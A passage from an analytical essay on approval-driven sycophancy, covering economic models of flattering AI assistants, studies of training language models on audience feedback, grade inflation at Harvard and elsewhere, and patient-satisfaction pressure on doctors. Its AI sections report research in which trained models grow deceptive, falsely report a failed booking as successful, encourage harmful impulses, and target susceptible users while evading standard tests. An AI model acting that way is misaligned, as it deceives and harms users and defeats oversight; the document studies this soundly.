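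A sensible estimate lies between the user's initial opinion and the assistant's evidence. In this theory, precision is the weight that the evidence deserves, from 0 to 1. Suppose the user thinks a house is worth $300,000 and the evidence points to $400,000. An assistant with a precision of 0.8 would answer $380,000, and one with a precision of 0.5 would answer $350,000. More precise assistants therefore give answers further from the user's opinion. A company that advertises a precision of 0.8 but delivers 0.5 has a reason to exaggerate, by moving answers further from the user's opinion than the assistant's best estimate is.

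If the user never checks answers, the company does best to multiply every departure from the user's opinion by √(0.8 / 0.5), or about 1.26. That turns $350,000 into about $363,000 and makes the assistant's answers as widely spread overall as those of the advertised one. Checking makes exaggeration riskier because it reveals the true value, but checking at any constant rate only reduces exaggeration. Even if the user checks every answer, the best factor is 1.09, which gives about $355,000.

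A check hurts the company even when the answer was honest, because a less precise estimate tends to land further from the truth. To calculate the cost, let *r* be the uncertainty (measured as variance) that remains after an honest answer, divided by what would remain if the assistant were as precise as advertised:

*r* = (1 − actual precision) / (1 − advertised precision).

The average cost of a check is then

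½ × (*r* − 1 − ln *r*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is in log odds, meaning the logarithm of the odds that the assistant is as good as advertised. With precisions of 0.5 and 0.8, *r* is 2.5 and the cost is about 0.29. For a user who starts at even odds, a loss of that size lowers the probability from 50% to about 43%.

The loss from a check rises steeply when the company advertises more precision than it delivers. In Cheng and Reshidi's illustration, where actual precision is 0.3 and advertised precision is 0.97, a check lowers the natural log-odds by about 9.6, enough to turn even odds into roughly 1 in 15,000.

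Sycophancy becomes worthwhile when the company can avoid these checks. It can do so if users mostly check answers that surprise them, but not if they check all answers equally often. Moving an answer slightly toward the user's opinion makes a check less likely and barely reduces the answer's accuracy. In the illustration, the user checks about a quarter of very surprising answers and hardly any expected ones. The company then does best to shade about 85% of answers toward the user's opinion and exaggerate the rest, which are so surprising that a little shading would barely reduce the chance of a check.

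The smaller the gap between actual and advertised precision, the more users' checking must differ between expected and unexpected answers for the theory to guarantee sycophancy. With an actual precision of 0.5 and an advertised precision of 0.8, it guarantees some sycophancy if users check fewer than about 19% of the answers they expected and nearly all the others. No pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy, though sycophancy fades as the assistant becomes nearly as good as advertised. The theory does not include training rewards for agreement, so removing them would not remove this incentive.

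Real companies probably don't calculate any of this, but one that kept whichever version retained the most users could arrive at the same policy by trial and error. The assumption that users know exactly how the company distorts its answers is less plausible, and it is even stronger than Conlon and Schwardmann's assumption that users correct for slant. Cheng and Reshidi also assume a pattern of checking without measuring it. Experiments in which people called a sycophantic assistant objective indirectly support their assumption, since those people had little reason to check an answer they considered fair.

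### Providers with different aims

Competition might also help users when every provider is biased, as long as the biases differ. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults assistants sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, and each company cares about the patient but adds 0.3 to the value of its own drug.

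| | Value of drug A | Value of drug B |
|---|---|---|
| To the patient | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| To company A | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| To company B | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average of the two companies | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The average is 0.15 above the patient's value for both drugs, so the companies' commercial interests cancel out. More generally, Collina and colleagues require that some nonnegative weighted average of the providers' aims match the user's, apart from a constant and an error of at most ε. In the version of the theory closest to a consumer market, users evaluate all the assistants and pick the one that serves them best. The theory predicts they will end up at most 2ε worse off than with an assistant that fully shared their aims.

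To see why, suppose both assistants recommend drug B. Either company could replace its assistant with an honest one, and the doctor would switch to it. Company A would gain from doing so because it values drug A more than drug B, so the bad advice can't last. The same argument works with more providers. Advice that made the user much better off would also raise the weighted average of how well the providers' aims are met, so at least one provider would gain by offering it.

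The argument fails if every provider gains from agreeing with the user. Suppose a user is inclined to quit a job, but quitting would be worth 0.4 to them and staying 0.6. If every provider adds 0.3 to the option the user already favors, each values quitting at 0.7 and staying at 0.6, and so does every weighted average of the providers' values. No provider would gain by persuading the user to stay, so all of them could go on encouraging the user to quit. The guarantee doesn't help here, because even with the smallest possible error, 0.15, it ensures the user only 0.6 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 they would get from quitting.

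Today's assistants behave more like this case than like the drug companies, since every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favored the user's leaning on average. But some models did so more strongly than others, and a weighted average can put all its weight on the least biased provider. A single candid provider would therefore be enough to restore the guarantee, if users recognized that its advice was better.

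It is doubtful that users would recognize this. Collina and colleagues assume that users correctly work out how much each assistant would help them, and they call their analysis highly stylized. The providers in their model also care about what users do, not about being chosen. Real companies make money when people choose their assistants, which should push them toward honesty if people choose the assistant that helps them most, and toward sycophancy if people choose the one that agrees with them.

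Tests of the theory suggest that combining assistants helps only to the extent that their errors differ. The researchers created 100 simulated movie critics by rewording one set of instructions, and compared their scores with real viewers' average ratings. The best weighted combinations had squared errors more than 70% smaller than the best single critic's. But a plain average of all the critics did worse than the best one, which suggests that some of their errors were in the same direction.

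A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers many users who want different things. If providers can tailor their assistants to each user, then under a similar condition every user does about as well as they would with an assistant that shared their aims. If each provider must offer everyone the same assistant, competition can leave all the assistants uninformative, because a provider may withhold information from all users if it dislikes what some of them would do with it.

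In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, by contrast, a newspaper stays honest because it serves a mixed audience with a single report. The two theories make different assumptions about how well users can judge quality. Tailoring helps users who can tell good advice from bad, but it makes users who take agreement as a sign of quality easier to please. So far the evidence on real assistants is more worrying than the follow-up's theory, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that most models agreed inappropriately more often when given a short profile of the user.

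Competition may not keep providers different, either. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, describe two platforms that initially offer different models, giving users an average quality of 0.85. When a new model becomes available, both platforms switch to it to win users, and average quality falls to 0.84. The loss is small, but the example shows that adding a model can leave users with less choice.

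### Training for approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated what happens when developers train a model to win over an audience. Two small language models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions at a time, and 20 customers, voters or readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

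The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs, as do its election figures. The table instead shows each model's own results for the variant that used comments. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model. Text counts as "deceptive" if another language model found misrepresentation or disinformation in it.

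| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six runs, even though the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The most striking figure in the abstract, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so gaining popularity did not always require more deception.

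The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and education instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose on average, but disinformation in elections did not.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), about the same as in the simulation, so the training made the pitches more appealing to humans. Only about 1 in 40 of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, so the result doesn't show that people rewarded deception. Most of the model's advantage must have come from something else, such as a livelier style.

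The participants also never received the products. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. A real buyer could discover the mistake on opening the package, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrication. Their simulation, like an A/B test that records only immediate reactions, would miss that penalty. As in an A/B test, the model competed against other versions of itself rather than against a rival company. The simulation did not measure agreement with the audience's opinions, so it is only indirect evidence about sycophancy.

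### Targeting the users who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI used in training the HH update. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, a small model, on simulated users' ratings. Llama-3-8B also simulated the users, except in one set of conversations, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings.

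The model's behavior was almost entirely acceptable before this training, but it learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and it agreed with extreme political opinions. When a flight-booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, which they could not immediately check. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

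In those experiments, every user rewarded the bad behavior. The researchers then changed the therapy-like conversations so that only 2% of users gave good ratings to answers that encouraged their harmful impulses. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their impulses, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they give encouragement a thumbs-up 90% of the time and caution 30% of the time. The other 98% give encouragement a thumbs-up 20% of the time and caution 80% of the time. Cautioning everyone gets a thumbs-up in 79.0% of conversations, and encouraging everyone gets one in 21.4%. Encouraging the susceptible users and cautioning the rest gets one in 80.2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets more approval by treating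 them differently, however small the susceptible group is.

A company looking at the average would see a rise of 1.2 points and might take it for a modest improvement. Standard tests might also miss the problem. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored the same as before on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. It had learned to show the behavior only with certain users, and nothing in those tests triggered it. Hired raters pose less of this risk, since a model usually has no information about the person rating its answers.

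Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce harm, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

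The researchers set the share of susceptible users in advance, so the simulation can't show how many real people respond that way. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic, but argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users behaves this way. Data from real use make such a minority plausible. Users who had adopted a false belief in conversations with Claude gave more thumbs-up than average, and some ChatGPT users sent Altman delighted messages in the weeks before HH. Neither finding shows that a company's training taught an assistant to single these people out.

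The simulations also leave out what happens to users outside the conversation. Simulated users don't lose money on a bad plan, compare notes with a friend, read posts mocking their assistant or cancel a subscription. In a real market, these things could punish sycophancy, as public mockery did within days in April 2025. The simulations show what training on approval can do without such reactions, but not how strongly real users would react.

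### Where competition should punish agreement

Across these theories, an agreeable assistant is most likely to lose users when they can check its answers. Programmers run their code whether or not they expected it to work, so they check agreeable answers too. Someone who asks whether they were right to cut off a friend is probably more likely to seek a second opinion after being told they were wrong. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, this habit of checking unwelcome answers more often than agreeable ones makes sycophancy profitable for the company.

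Timing matters because companies choose quickly between versions of an assistant. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, the truth hurts a newspaper only if readers learn it while they are still deciding whether to trust the paper. A user who discovers the harm from flattery a year later can still leave, but the A/B test that led the company to choose the flattering version will have ended long before, with that user recorded as satisfied.

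Consulting several assistants helps only if they don't share a bias. Suppose each of two assistants endorses 60% of bad plans. If their mistakes are independent, both will endorse a given bad plan 36% of the time, and the user will hear at least one objection the other 64%. If both simply respond to the user's enthusiasm, they will endorse the same plans, and the second opinion will make the user more confident without adding any information. A user can reduce this risk by describing the plan as somebody else's, which removes the cue that both assistants would otherwise follow.

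## University grades and student evaluations

At most universities, students rate their teachers at the end of a course, and the university may use these ratings to decide whom to hire or promote. Students also choose many of their courses, and a department that attracts few students will struggle to justify new posts. A teacher can respond to both pressures by teaching better or by grading more generously. Universities also record how students do in later courses, so researchers can check whether the teachers students liked also taught them the most.

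### How far grades have risen

*Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025) reports that A's, not counting A-minuses, made up 24% of Harvard undergraduate grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. Amanda Claybaugh, Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, also surveyed teachers, and about half said they could not give students the grades they had earned. Grades have risen elsewhere too, though less sharply. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) reports that average American college grades have risen by 0.35 points on a four-point scale since the mid-1980s.

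Better students could account for some of the rise in grades. Harvard's students reported 6.30 hours of work outside class per course each week in spring 2025, up from 5.55 ten years earlier. The class that entered in 2025 had a median high school average of 3.89 out of 4, but high school grades have risen as well, and Denning and colleagues note that test scores have not kept pace. Claybaugh thinks most of Harvard's increase is inflation, since few teachers believe 60% of the work they see is exceptional.

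Competition for students is only one of several causes of rising grades at Harvard. Administrators urged teachers for a decade to remember how stressed their students were. Grades jumped during the year of remote teaching, and many teachers replaced exams with frequent small assignments, which tend to reward effort. Harvard made student evaluations compulsory for teachers in 2008. Claybaugh believes this intensified the pressure, but the fastest rise in grades came nearly a decade later.

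### Using later courses to measure teaching

Students may do well on a course's final exam because they learned the subject, or because the teacher coached them for that exam. Their results in the next course are a better measure of learning, because students who only memorized the answers will struggle there. To make the comparison between teachers fair, students must not choose their teachers, since the best students might all pick the same one. The later course must also be compulsory, because students put off the subject by a bad teacher would otherwise never take it.

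These conditions existed at the US Air Force Academy. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The registrar assigned students to calculus professors at random, and all students in the course took the same exam. The professors graded it together, each marking a different question for every student, so they had almost no way to be lenient with their own students. All students, including humanities majors, then had to take Calculus II and six engineering courses.

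Professors whose students did well on the first calculus exam tended to get good ratings. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.36, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. But professors whose students did well in later courses tended to get worse ratings, with a correlation of −0.31. The professor who ranked last by students' later performance ranked sixth in the ratings. Students of less experienced professors did better on the first exam but worse in later courses than students of more experienced ones. Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced professors may have taught more closely to the exam, which all the professors saw in advance.

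The study's correlation of −0.68 between the rankings by immediate and later results probably overstates how far the two kinds of success conflict. Its direct estimate of how the two vary together implies a correlation of only about −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The finding about ratings is somewhat firmer. On each of six evaluation questions, professors with higher scores had students who did worse later, though the result was only marginally significant for three of the questions.

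*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) reached a similar conclusion at Bocconi, an Italian university that taught economics, management and law. It followed students who entered in 1998, whom the university had randomly assigned to classes with a common syllabus and exam. In the 2011 version of the paper, a teacher who was one standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses got ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well on the exam for the same course got better ratings, as at the Academy.

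Braga and colleagues theorize that good teachers make students work hard, and that students rate a course partly by how pleasant it was. Weaker students find the work most unpleasant, so they should rate good teachers more harshly than other students do. The data fit this, since classes with more high-ability students gave ratings closer to the teachers' real effectiveness. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, even though they were rating the whole term's teaching.

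Students of the best teacher in a course later scored about 3% higher on average than students of the worst, which the researchers estimate was worth 160 to 200 euros a year in starting pay. These students had little chance of noticing that a popular but less effective teacher had lowered their later grades and pay, because nobody could trace a difference of that size to a first-year mathematics lecturer.

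### Do ratings measure anything useful?

Most research on student evaluations covers only results in the same course. Researchers take a course with many sections and a common exam, and check whether sections with higher-rated teachers had higher average scores. Earlier reviews of these studies found a moderate relationship. Cohen's 1981 review put the correlation at about 0.43, which would make ratings a rough guide to teaching.

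Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, reanalyzed the earlier reviews, added newer studies, and concluded that ratings and learning are unrelated. They attribute the earlier positive results to small studies and to researchers' tendency to publish positive findings. In a study of ten course sections, chance alone typically shifts the correlation by about 0.33, compared with about 0.10 in a study of a hundred. If researchers mostly publish the small studies that happen to find a positive correlation, the published average will be well above zero even if ratings are unrelated to learning. The large studies, where chance matters less, found little or no relationship.

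*Student Evaluations Of Teaching*, an earlier review in the Journal of Marketing Education, found a small average relationship between evaluations and learning. The relationship varied with the subject and the teacher, and it was weaker when learning was measured more objectively.

The best defense of evaluations is that they were meant to do more than predict exam scores. Students know whether lectures were clear, whether the teacher turned up, and whether they got useful comments on their work. The Air Force data partly support this defense, because ratings there reflected results on an exam that professors could not grade leniently. Students were noticing something about the teaching, even if the effect did not last. A university might also care about students' satisfaction for its own sake, though Braga and colleagues doubt that many people consider this the purpose of higher education.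 Still, these arguments don't justify using ratings to decide which teachers to promote, since the teachers who are rated highly may leave students worse prepared.

### Does lenient grading buy ratings or students?

Teachers at the Air Force Academy and Bocconi had little opportunity to raise their ratings by giving higher grades, because Academy teachers graded jointly and Bocconi students rated their teachers before taking the exam. Other studies do link higher grades to better ratings. According to Braga and colleagues, Krautmann and Sander (1999) found that among teachers whose students had learned the same amount, those who gave higher grades got better ratings. In *Grade Inflation* (2003), the statistician Valen Johnson argued that Duke University students gave better ratings when they expected better grades, and that they were drawn to courses with lenient grading.

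At Harvard, the effect of grades on course ratings looks small. Claybaugh cites an internal analysis in which a course's grades barely predicted its ratings, and its workload didn't predict them at all. This may be partly because grades have become so similar across courses. If students can get an A in almost every course, grades can't explain much of the difference in ratings between courses, even if students would give lower ratings to a teacher who stopped giving A's.

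Harvard's teachers nonetheless believe that strict grading hurts their ratings, and this belief may be enough to keep grades high. Teachers without tenure worry most because they fear losing a job over low ratings. Companies could make the same mistake with AI assistants by adding praise because they assume users want it.

### What leniency costs students later

Lenient grading could harm students by giving them less reason to study. Denning and colleagues tested this with records from high schools in Los Angeles and Maryland. They measured each teacher's grade inflation as the difference between the grades the teacher gave and the grades predicted by students' test scores and other characteristics. Having math and English teachers who were one standard deviation more lenient lowered students' test scores the next year by about 0.02 standard deviations. It also made them slightly less likely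 to finish high school. In Maryland, where the researchers could follow students into work, it reduced their earnings.

They estimate that a teacher who is one standard deviation more lenient reduces students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872 for each year of teaching. If the teacher has 100 students that year, each loses about $2,100 over their whole career, which is far too little for any one student to notice.

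Teachers who were more willing to turn an F into a passing grade made their students less likely to repeat a year and more likely to graduate, but had little long-term effect on them. Failing may lead a student to give up on school, while getting an A for B-level work gives a student less reason to study. The researchers therefore argue that whether leniency harms students depends on the kind of leniency.

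These were high school students, who mostly don't rate their teachers and have less freedom to choose them than college students do. But Denning and colleagues cite a similar result from the US Naval Academy, where Insler and colleagues (2021) used random assignment and found that students of lenient instructors tended to do worse in later courses.

### A student knows that they want an A

The pressure for leniency is more open in grading than in an assistant's advice. A student who picks an easy course usually does so knowingly, unlike the person who asked about fasting. A student can also still put an A on a job application after learning it was undeserved, whereas a false answer loses its value once the user realizes it is false.

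Employers and graduate schools use grades to compare applicants, so a student benefits from a high grade as long as they believe it. When most students get A's, an A helps less and a lower grade does more harm. "We are terrified of the A-," one Harvard student told Claybaugh's office. Students therefore have to look for easy courses just to keep up, even if they would have preferred stricter grading for everyone. By contrast, a user who gets honest advice about a business plan is no worse off when other users get flattery.

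Student evaluations resemble users' ratings of an assistant more closely than grades resemble its advice. Bocconi's students presumably rated the clarity of lectures sincerely, but they had to judge the teaching before seeing most of its consequences.

### Why one department can't easily stop

Harvard departments compete for students because enrollment brings teaching work for graduate students and sometimes permission to hire more professors. One teacher told Claybaugh that grading was "in a race to the bottom" and called it a classic game theory problem.

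To see why, suppose two departments share 200 students. If both grade the same way, each gets 100, but if only one is lenient, it takes 30 students from the other. Suppose also that each department values honest grading as much as 20 extra students. The table shows how well a department does, counted in students, for each combination of choices.

| | Other department is strict | Other department is lenient |
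|---|---|---|
| Grade strictly | 120 | 90 |
| Grade leniently | 130 | 100 |

Each department does better by being lenient, whatever the other one does. Both therefore end up with 100, although both would have 120 if they could agree to be strict. This can happen even if students don't prefer a university where everyone gets an A, as long as some of them move when one department offers more A's than another.

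Universities face a similar problem with one another. If a university lowers its grades, its graduates will compete for jobs with graduates from elsewhere who have higher averages, and not every employer will know that the university grades more strictly. Colleges have tried to solve this by giving employers more information, and have tried to limit competition among their own departments with rules that bind all of them.

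### Cornell, Wellesley and Princeton

Cornell decided to publish the median grade for each course so that people reading a transcript could tell an A in a hard course from an A in an easy one. It put the medians online years before adding them to transcripts, so students could use them to choose courses before most employers could use them to judge applicants. Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman (2009), in *Grade Information and Grade Inflation*, found that students then moved toward leniently graded courses, which contributed to further grade inflation. Claybaugh writes that at Cornell and at Dartmouth, which tried the same thing, only the most dedicated students took harder courses.

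In 2004, Wellesley College began capping the average grade in most of its courses at a B-plus. Economics and the sciences already graded strictly enough, so the rule mainly affected the humanities and the other social sciences. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, compared the two groups of departments before and after the change. Grades, enrollment, the number of majors and students' ratings of professors all fell in the departments that had to become stricter. Gaps in grades between racial groups also widened.

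This is better evidence that leniency attracts students and ratings than a comparison of strict and lenient teachers would be, because those teachers may differ in many other ways. Some students may have rated professors lower because they resented the policy, but that wouldn't easily explain why fewer chose those majors. The lost enrollment was not necessarily a harm, since the humanities had been offering higher grades than economics and some of their students may have come for that reason.

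In 2004, Princeton set a target that A-range grades make up no more than 35% of the grades in each department's undergraduate courses, and it dropped the target in 2014. Wellesley also eventually dropped its limit. Both policies applied to whole colleges, so they reduced competition among departments but not competition with other universities. They also remained unpopular with students, who could blame their own college for a B-plus that might have been an A elsewhere.

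### Harvard's cap on A's

Harvard first tried persuasion. In her October 2025 report, Claybaugh asked teachers to compare their grades with those they had given ten years earlier and to consider bringing back exams. Fox News reported that the share of A's dropped from 60.2% in the previous academic year to 53.4% that fall. Yale's grades had stayed high when it tried raising awareness. But some of Harvard's teachers said that their ratings had gone down, and Claybaugh had to reassure them. The share of A's also did not drop in every subject. In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, Rinard (2026) reports that it rose in philosophy courses from 30% in 2015–16 to 62% in 2024–25 and 66% the year after.

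In May 2026, the faculty voted 458 to 201 for a binding limit, which takes effect in fall 2027. Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, the official account by the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, quotes Stuart Shieber, who led the committee behind the proposal, as saying that "everyone saw it, but no one faculty member could fix it alone". A course with *n* students may award at most

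0.2*n* + 4

A course can give A's to 20% of its students plus four more, with no limit on A-minuses. The extra four matter most in small classes. A seminar of 10 can give six A's, or 60%, while a lecture course with 150 students can give 34, or about 23%. The committee expects A's to fall to around a third of letter grades, their share in about 2010.

The faculty also voted to award honors and prizes by students' average percentile rank instead of their average grade. The rank compares a student with others in the same course, so an A should count for less in a course where most students get one. This reduces the reward for choosing easy courses, which Cornell's medians had made easier to find. But the ranks will not appear on transcripts, so employers will still see ordinary grades.

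Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* reports that 85% of students who responded to a survey by the undergraduate association opposed the cap. Some professors also objected. The classicist Richard Thomas feared that it would bring "cut-throat competition" to small classes that depend on students working together. In *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), the editorial board of the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, argued that a common standard is different from a common distribution, since the students in a very selective mathematics course may all do outstanding work.

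That objection would apply even more strongly to advice. A university can limit A's because grades are partly meant to rank students. If a developer limited how often its assistant could agree with users, the assistant would sometimes have to contradict people who were right.

Teachers can also avoid the cap by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (October 2026) reported that some performance courses were considering giving up letter grades, while others were adopting more concrete criteria. If many students chose courses without letter grades, departments could start competing for students by dropping letter grades instead. But such courses won't count toward the percentile rank used for honors, which may discourage ambitious students from taking many of them.

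It is too early to know whether the cap will work, and Harvard will review it after three years. Students have already accepted more work, which is encouraging. The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026) analyzed about 130,000 course evaluations and found that students in fall 2025 spent roughly 20% more time on work outside class than students in the same courses had two years earlier. The share of written comments with a negative tone stayed at about one in ten. Many courses became harder over the same period, so students had fewer easy ones to choose. The share of evaluations from courses with under four hours of work a week fell from 29% to 6%. But students may be less forgiving about fewer A's than about more work.

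The cap also leaves Harvard's graduates competing with those of other universities, and the committee said it hoped others would follow. The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026) describes a proposal to limit A's at Yale. The Daily Princetonian's *While other schools weigh grading reforms, Princeton remains silent* (2026) reported in September that most of Princeton's peers were acting against grade inflation, but that Princeton, which had tried to curb it two decades earlier, was not.

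## Patient satisfaction surveys and medical treatment

A patient who asks for antibiotics for a cold often sincerely believes they will help, whereas students usually know when they are choosing leniency. Antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds, but they can cause side effects and help bacteria become resistant. A doctor who refuses and explains why risks an unhappy patient. In the United States, patient ratings can now affect what hospitals and some doctors earn, which gives doctors another reason to write the prescription.

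### What the surveys ask and how they affect pay

HCAHPS (pronounced "H-caps") is the US government's survey of hospital patients. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, is responsible for it. According to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024), hospitals survey a random sample of adults between two days and six weeks after they go home. The survey has 32 questions, including 22 about the stay itself, such as whether nurses explained things clearly and whether the room was clean. Patients also give the hospital an overall rating.

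Press Ganey, which Medical Economics calls the nation's largest patient survey company, also surveys people who have visited a doctor's office or an emergency department. Its questionnaires typically ask patients to rate the doctor's friendliness, explanations and concern on a scale from very poor to very good, and to say how likely they are to recommend the doctor.

Medicare began requiring hospitals to report their HCAHPS survey results in July 2007, and began using the scores to adjust payments for patients discharged from October 2012 (CMS, *Supporting Statement A*, 2024). It withholds a small part of its payments to hospitals and returns it according to a total score. American Medical News (2012) reported that patient satisfaction made up 30% of that score and that the withheld part would rise to 2% in 2017. The survey's weight is now 25%, so it directly determines about 0.5% of those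 payments, or $500,000 for a hospital that receives $100 million.

A doctor can have more at stake than that, because some employers use satisfaction scores to set pay or decide whether to renew a contract. It is unclear how many do. *The effect of patient satisfaction scores on physician job satisfaction and burnout* surveyed 107 doctors who treat spine pain. Of these, 23 said that scores affected their pay, and 39 said that scores came up in performance reviews. A doctor's score can also rest on very few patients. If 19 patients give 100 points and an angry one gives zero, the average drops to 95, which may put the doctor near the bottom of a ranking when most patients give every doctor high scores.

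### What doctors say they did

In 2011, members of a state medical society told its officials that satisfaction scores were pushing them toward bad medicine. The society surveyed its members the next year, and *Impact of patient satisfaction ratings on physicians and clinical care* (Zgierska, Rabago and Miller, 2014) analyzes their answers. Of the 131 doctors who answered questions about their own practice, 55% said the surveys had led them to order a test they considered inappropriate. About half said they had prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic for the same reason, and 48% an inappropriate opioid painkiller. One doctor described giving "the occasional antibiotic to the frantic mother" who demanded it. A third had admitted someone to the hospital because of satisfaction scores, though none reported an unnecessary operation.

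These percentages don't apply to doctors in general. Only 155 of the society's roughly 4,000 members took part, more than half of them in emergency medicine, and those who resented the surveys had the most reason to reply. If no other members had prescribed inappropriate opioids, the 63 who admitted doing so would make up less than 2% of the society. Zgierska and colleagues add that some respondents may have been poor doctors who deserved their low scores. Most respondents didn't know their recent average score, so many may have been reacting to the idea of being scored more than to any particular result.

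Some evidence doesn't depend on doctors' own accounts. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of acute low back pain, in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans. These scans usually do little good for that condition. Practices that tie pay to satisfaction may differ from others in other ways, so the link with pay may not be causal. Doctors also give patients what they ask for when no survey is involved. In a randomized trial the paper also cites, patients' requests strongly influenced whether doctors prescribed antidepressants.

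Satisfaction scores can encourage leniency only if refusing a request lowers them. Jerant and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction*, using 1,319 visits to 56 family doctors at one academic health center in California. Patients rated the doctor and reported what they had asked for and whether they got it. The doctors granted about 85% of requests. Refusing a referral or a new medicine other than a painkiller or antibiotic lowered a doctor's rating by about 20 percentile points, and refusing a painkiller or laboratory test lowered it by about 10. These estimates adjust for differences in the patients' health, personality and worry about their health.

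A 20-point drop would take a doctor from the middle of the ratings to the 30th percentile if every patient reacted that way, but only a minority of visits end in a refusal. The study also did not assess whether the refusals were right. Some patients may have needed the referral, in which case the low rating was fair. Ratings did not clearly drop when doctors refused antibiotics, which patients had requested in less than a tenth of visits.

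### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

Telemedicine provides much larger samples. Patients see a doctor by video, often one they have never met, and rate the visit immediately afterward. Martinez and colleagues (2018) at the Cleveland Clinic studied 8,437 such visits for respiratory infections between 2013 and 2016. Healthcare Dive reports that the visits involved 85 doctors. Two thirds of the patients got antibiotics, about twice the share likely to have had a bacterial infection, according to an outside pediatrician quoted in Advisory Board's *Give me antibiotics—or else* (2018).

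About 90% of patients who got an antibiotic gave the doctor five stars, compared with 72% of those who got no prescription. Individual doctors prescribed antibiotics in anywhere from 19% to 90% of visits, and their prescribing rates correlated with their satisfaction ratings at 0.41 (NEJM, 2018). No doctor in the lower half for prescribing ranked in the top quarter for satisfaction.

However, patients may have wanted something other than an antibiotic. Of those who got a different kind of medicine, 86% gave five stars, so any prescription closed most of the gap. Prescribing a cough medicine shows the patient that the doctor took the illness seriously, and perhaps that the visit was worth paying for. If that is what patients wanted, doctors could please most of them without antibiotics.

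That is roughly what happened at another telemedicine company, which trained its staff in when to prescribe antibiotics and how to explain a refusal. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) covers 47,695 rated visits for colds and bronchitis, all by patients whose illness did not call for antibiotics.

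| Study | Visits with an antibiotic | Five stars with an antibiotic | Five stars with another medicine | Five stars with no prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez and colleagues | 66% | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| Kambam and colleagues | 14.8% | 97.7% | 95.6% | 92.4% |

The company's doctors and nurses prescribed antibiotics far less often and still had excellent ratings. The training may not account for all of this, since the study had no untrained comparison group, and patients in 2021 may have expected antibiotics less than those in earlier years. The study also left out conditions such as sinus infections, where antibiotics sometimes help.

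Kambam and colleagues question whether such small differences in ratings are meaningful. They probably don't matter to patients, but they could matter to a doctor whose employer ranks staff against one another. Martinez's team noted that employers usually judge doctors by percentile, though they also noted that patients may distinguish between 4.7 and 4.9 stars. Patients who left without a prescription were about three times as likely to give fewer than five stars as those who got an antibiotic, and the same was true in the earlier study. Training may therefore make refusals much less unpopular but still leave lenient doctors with higher ratings than strict ones.

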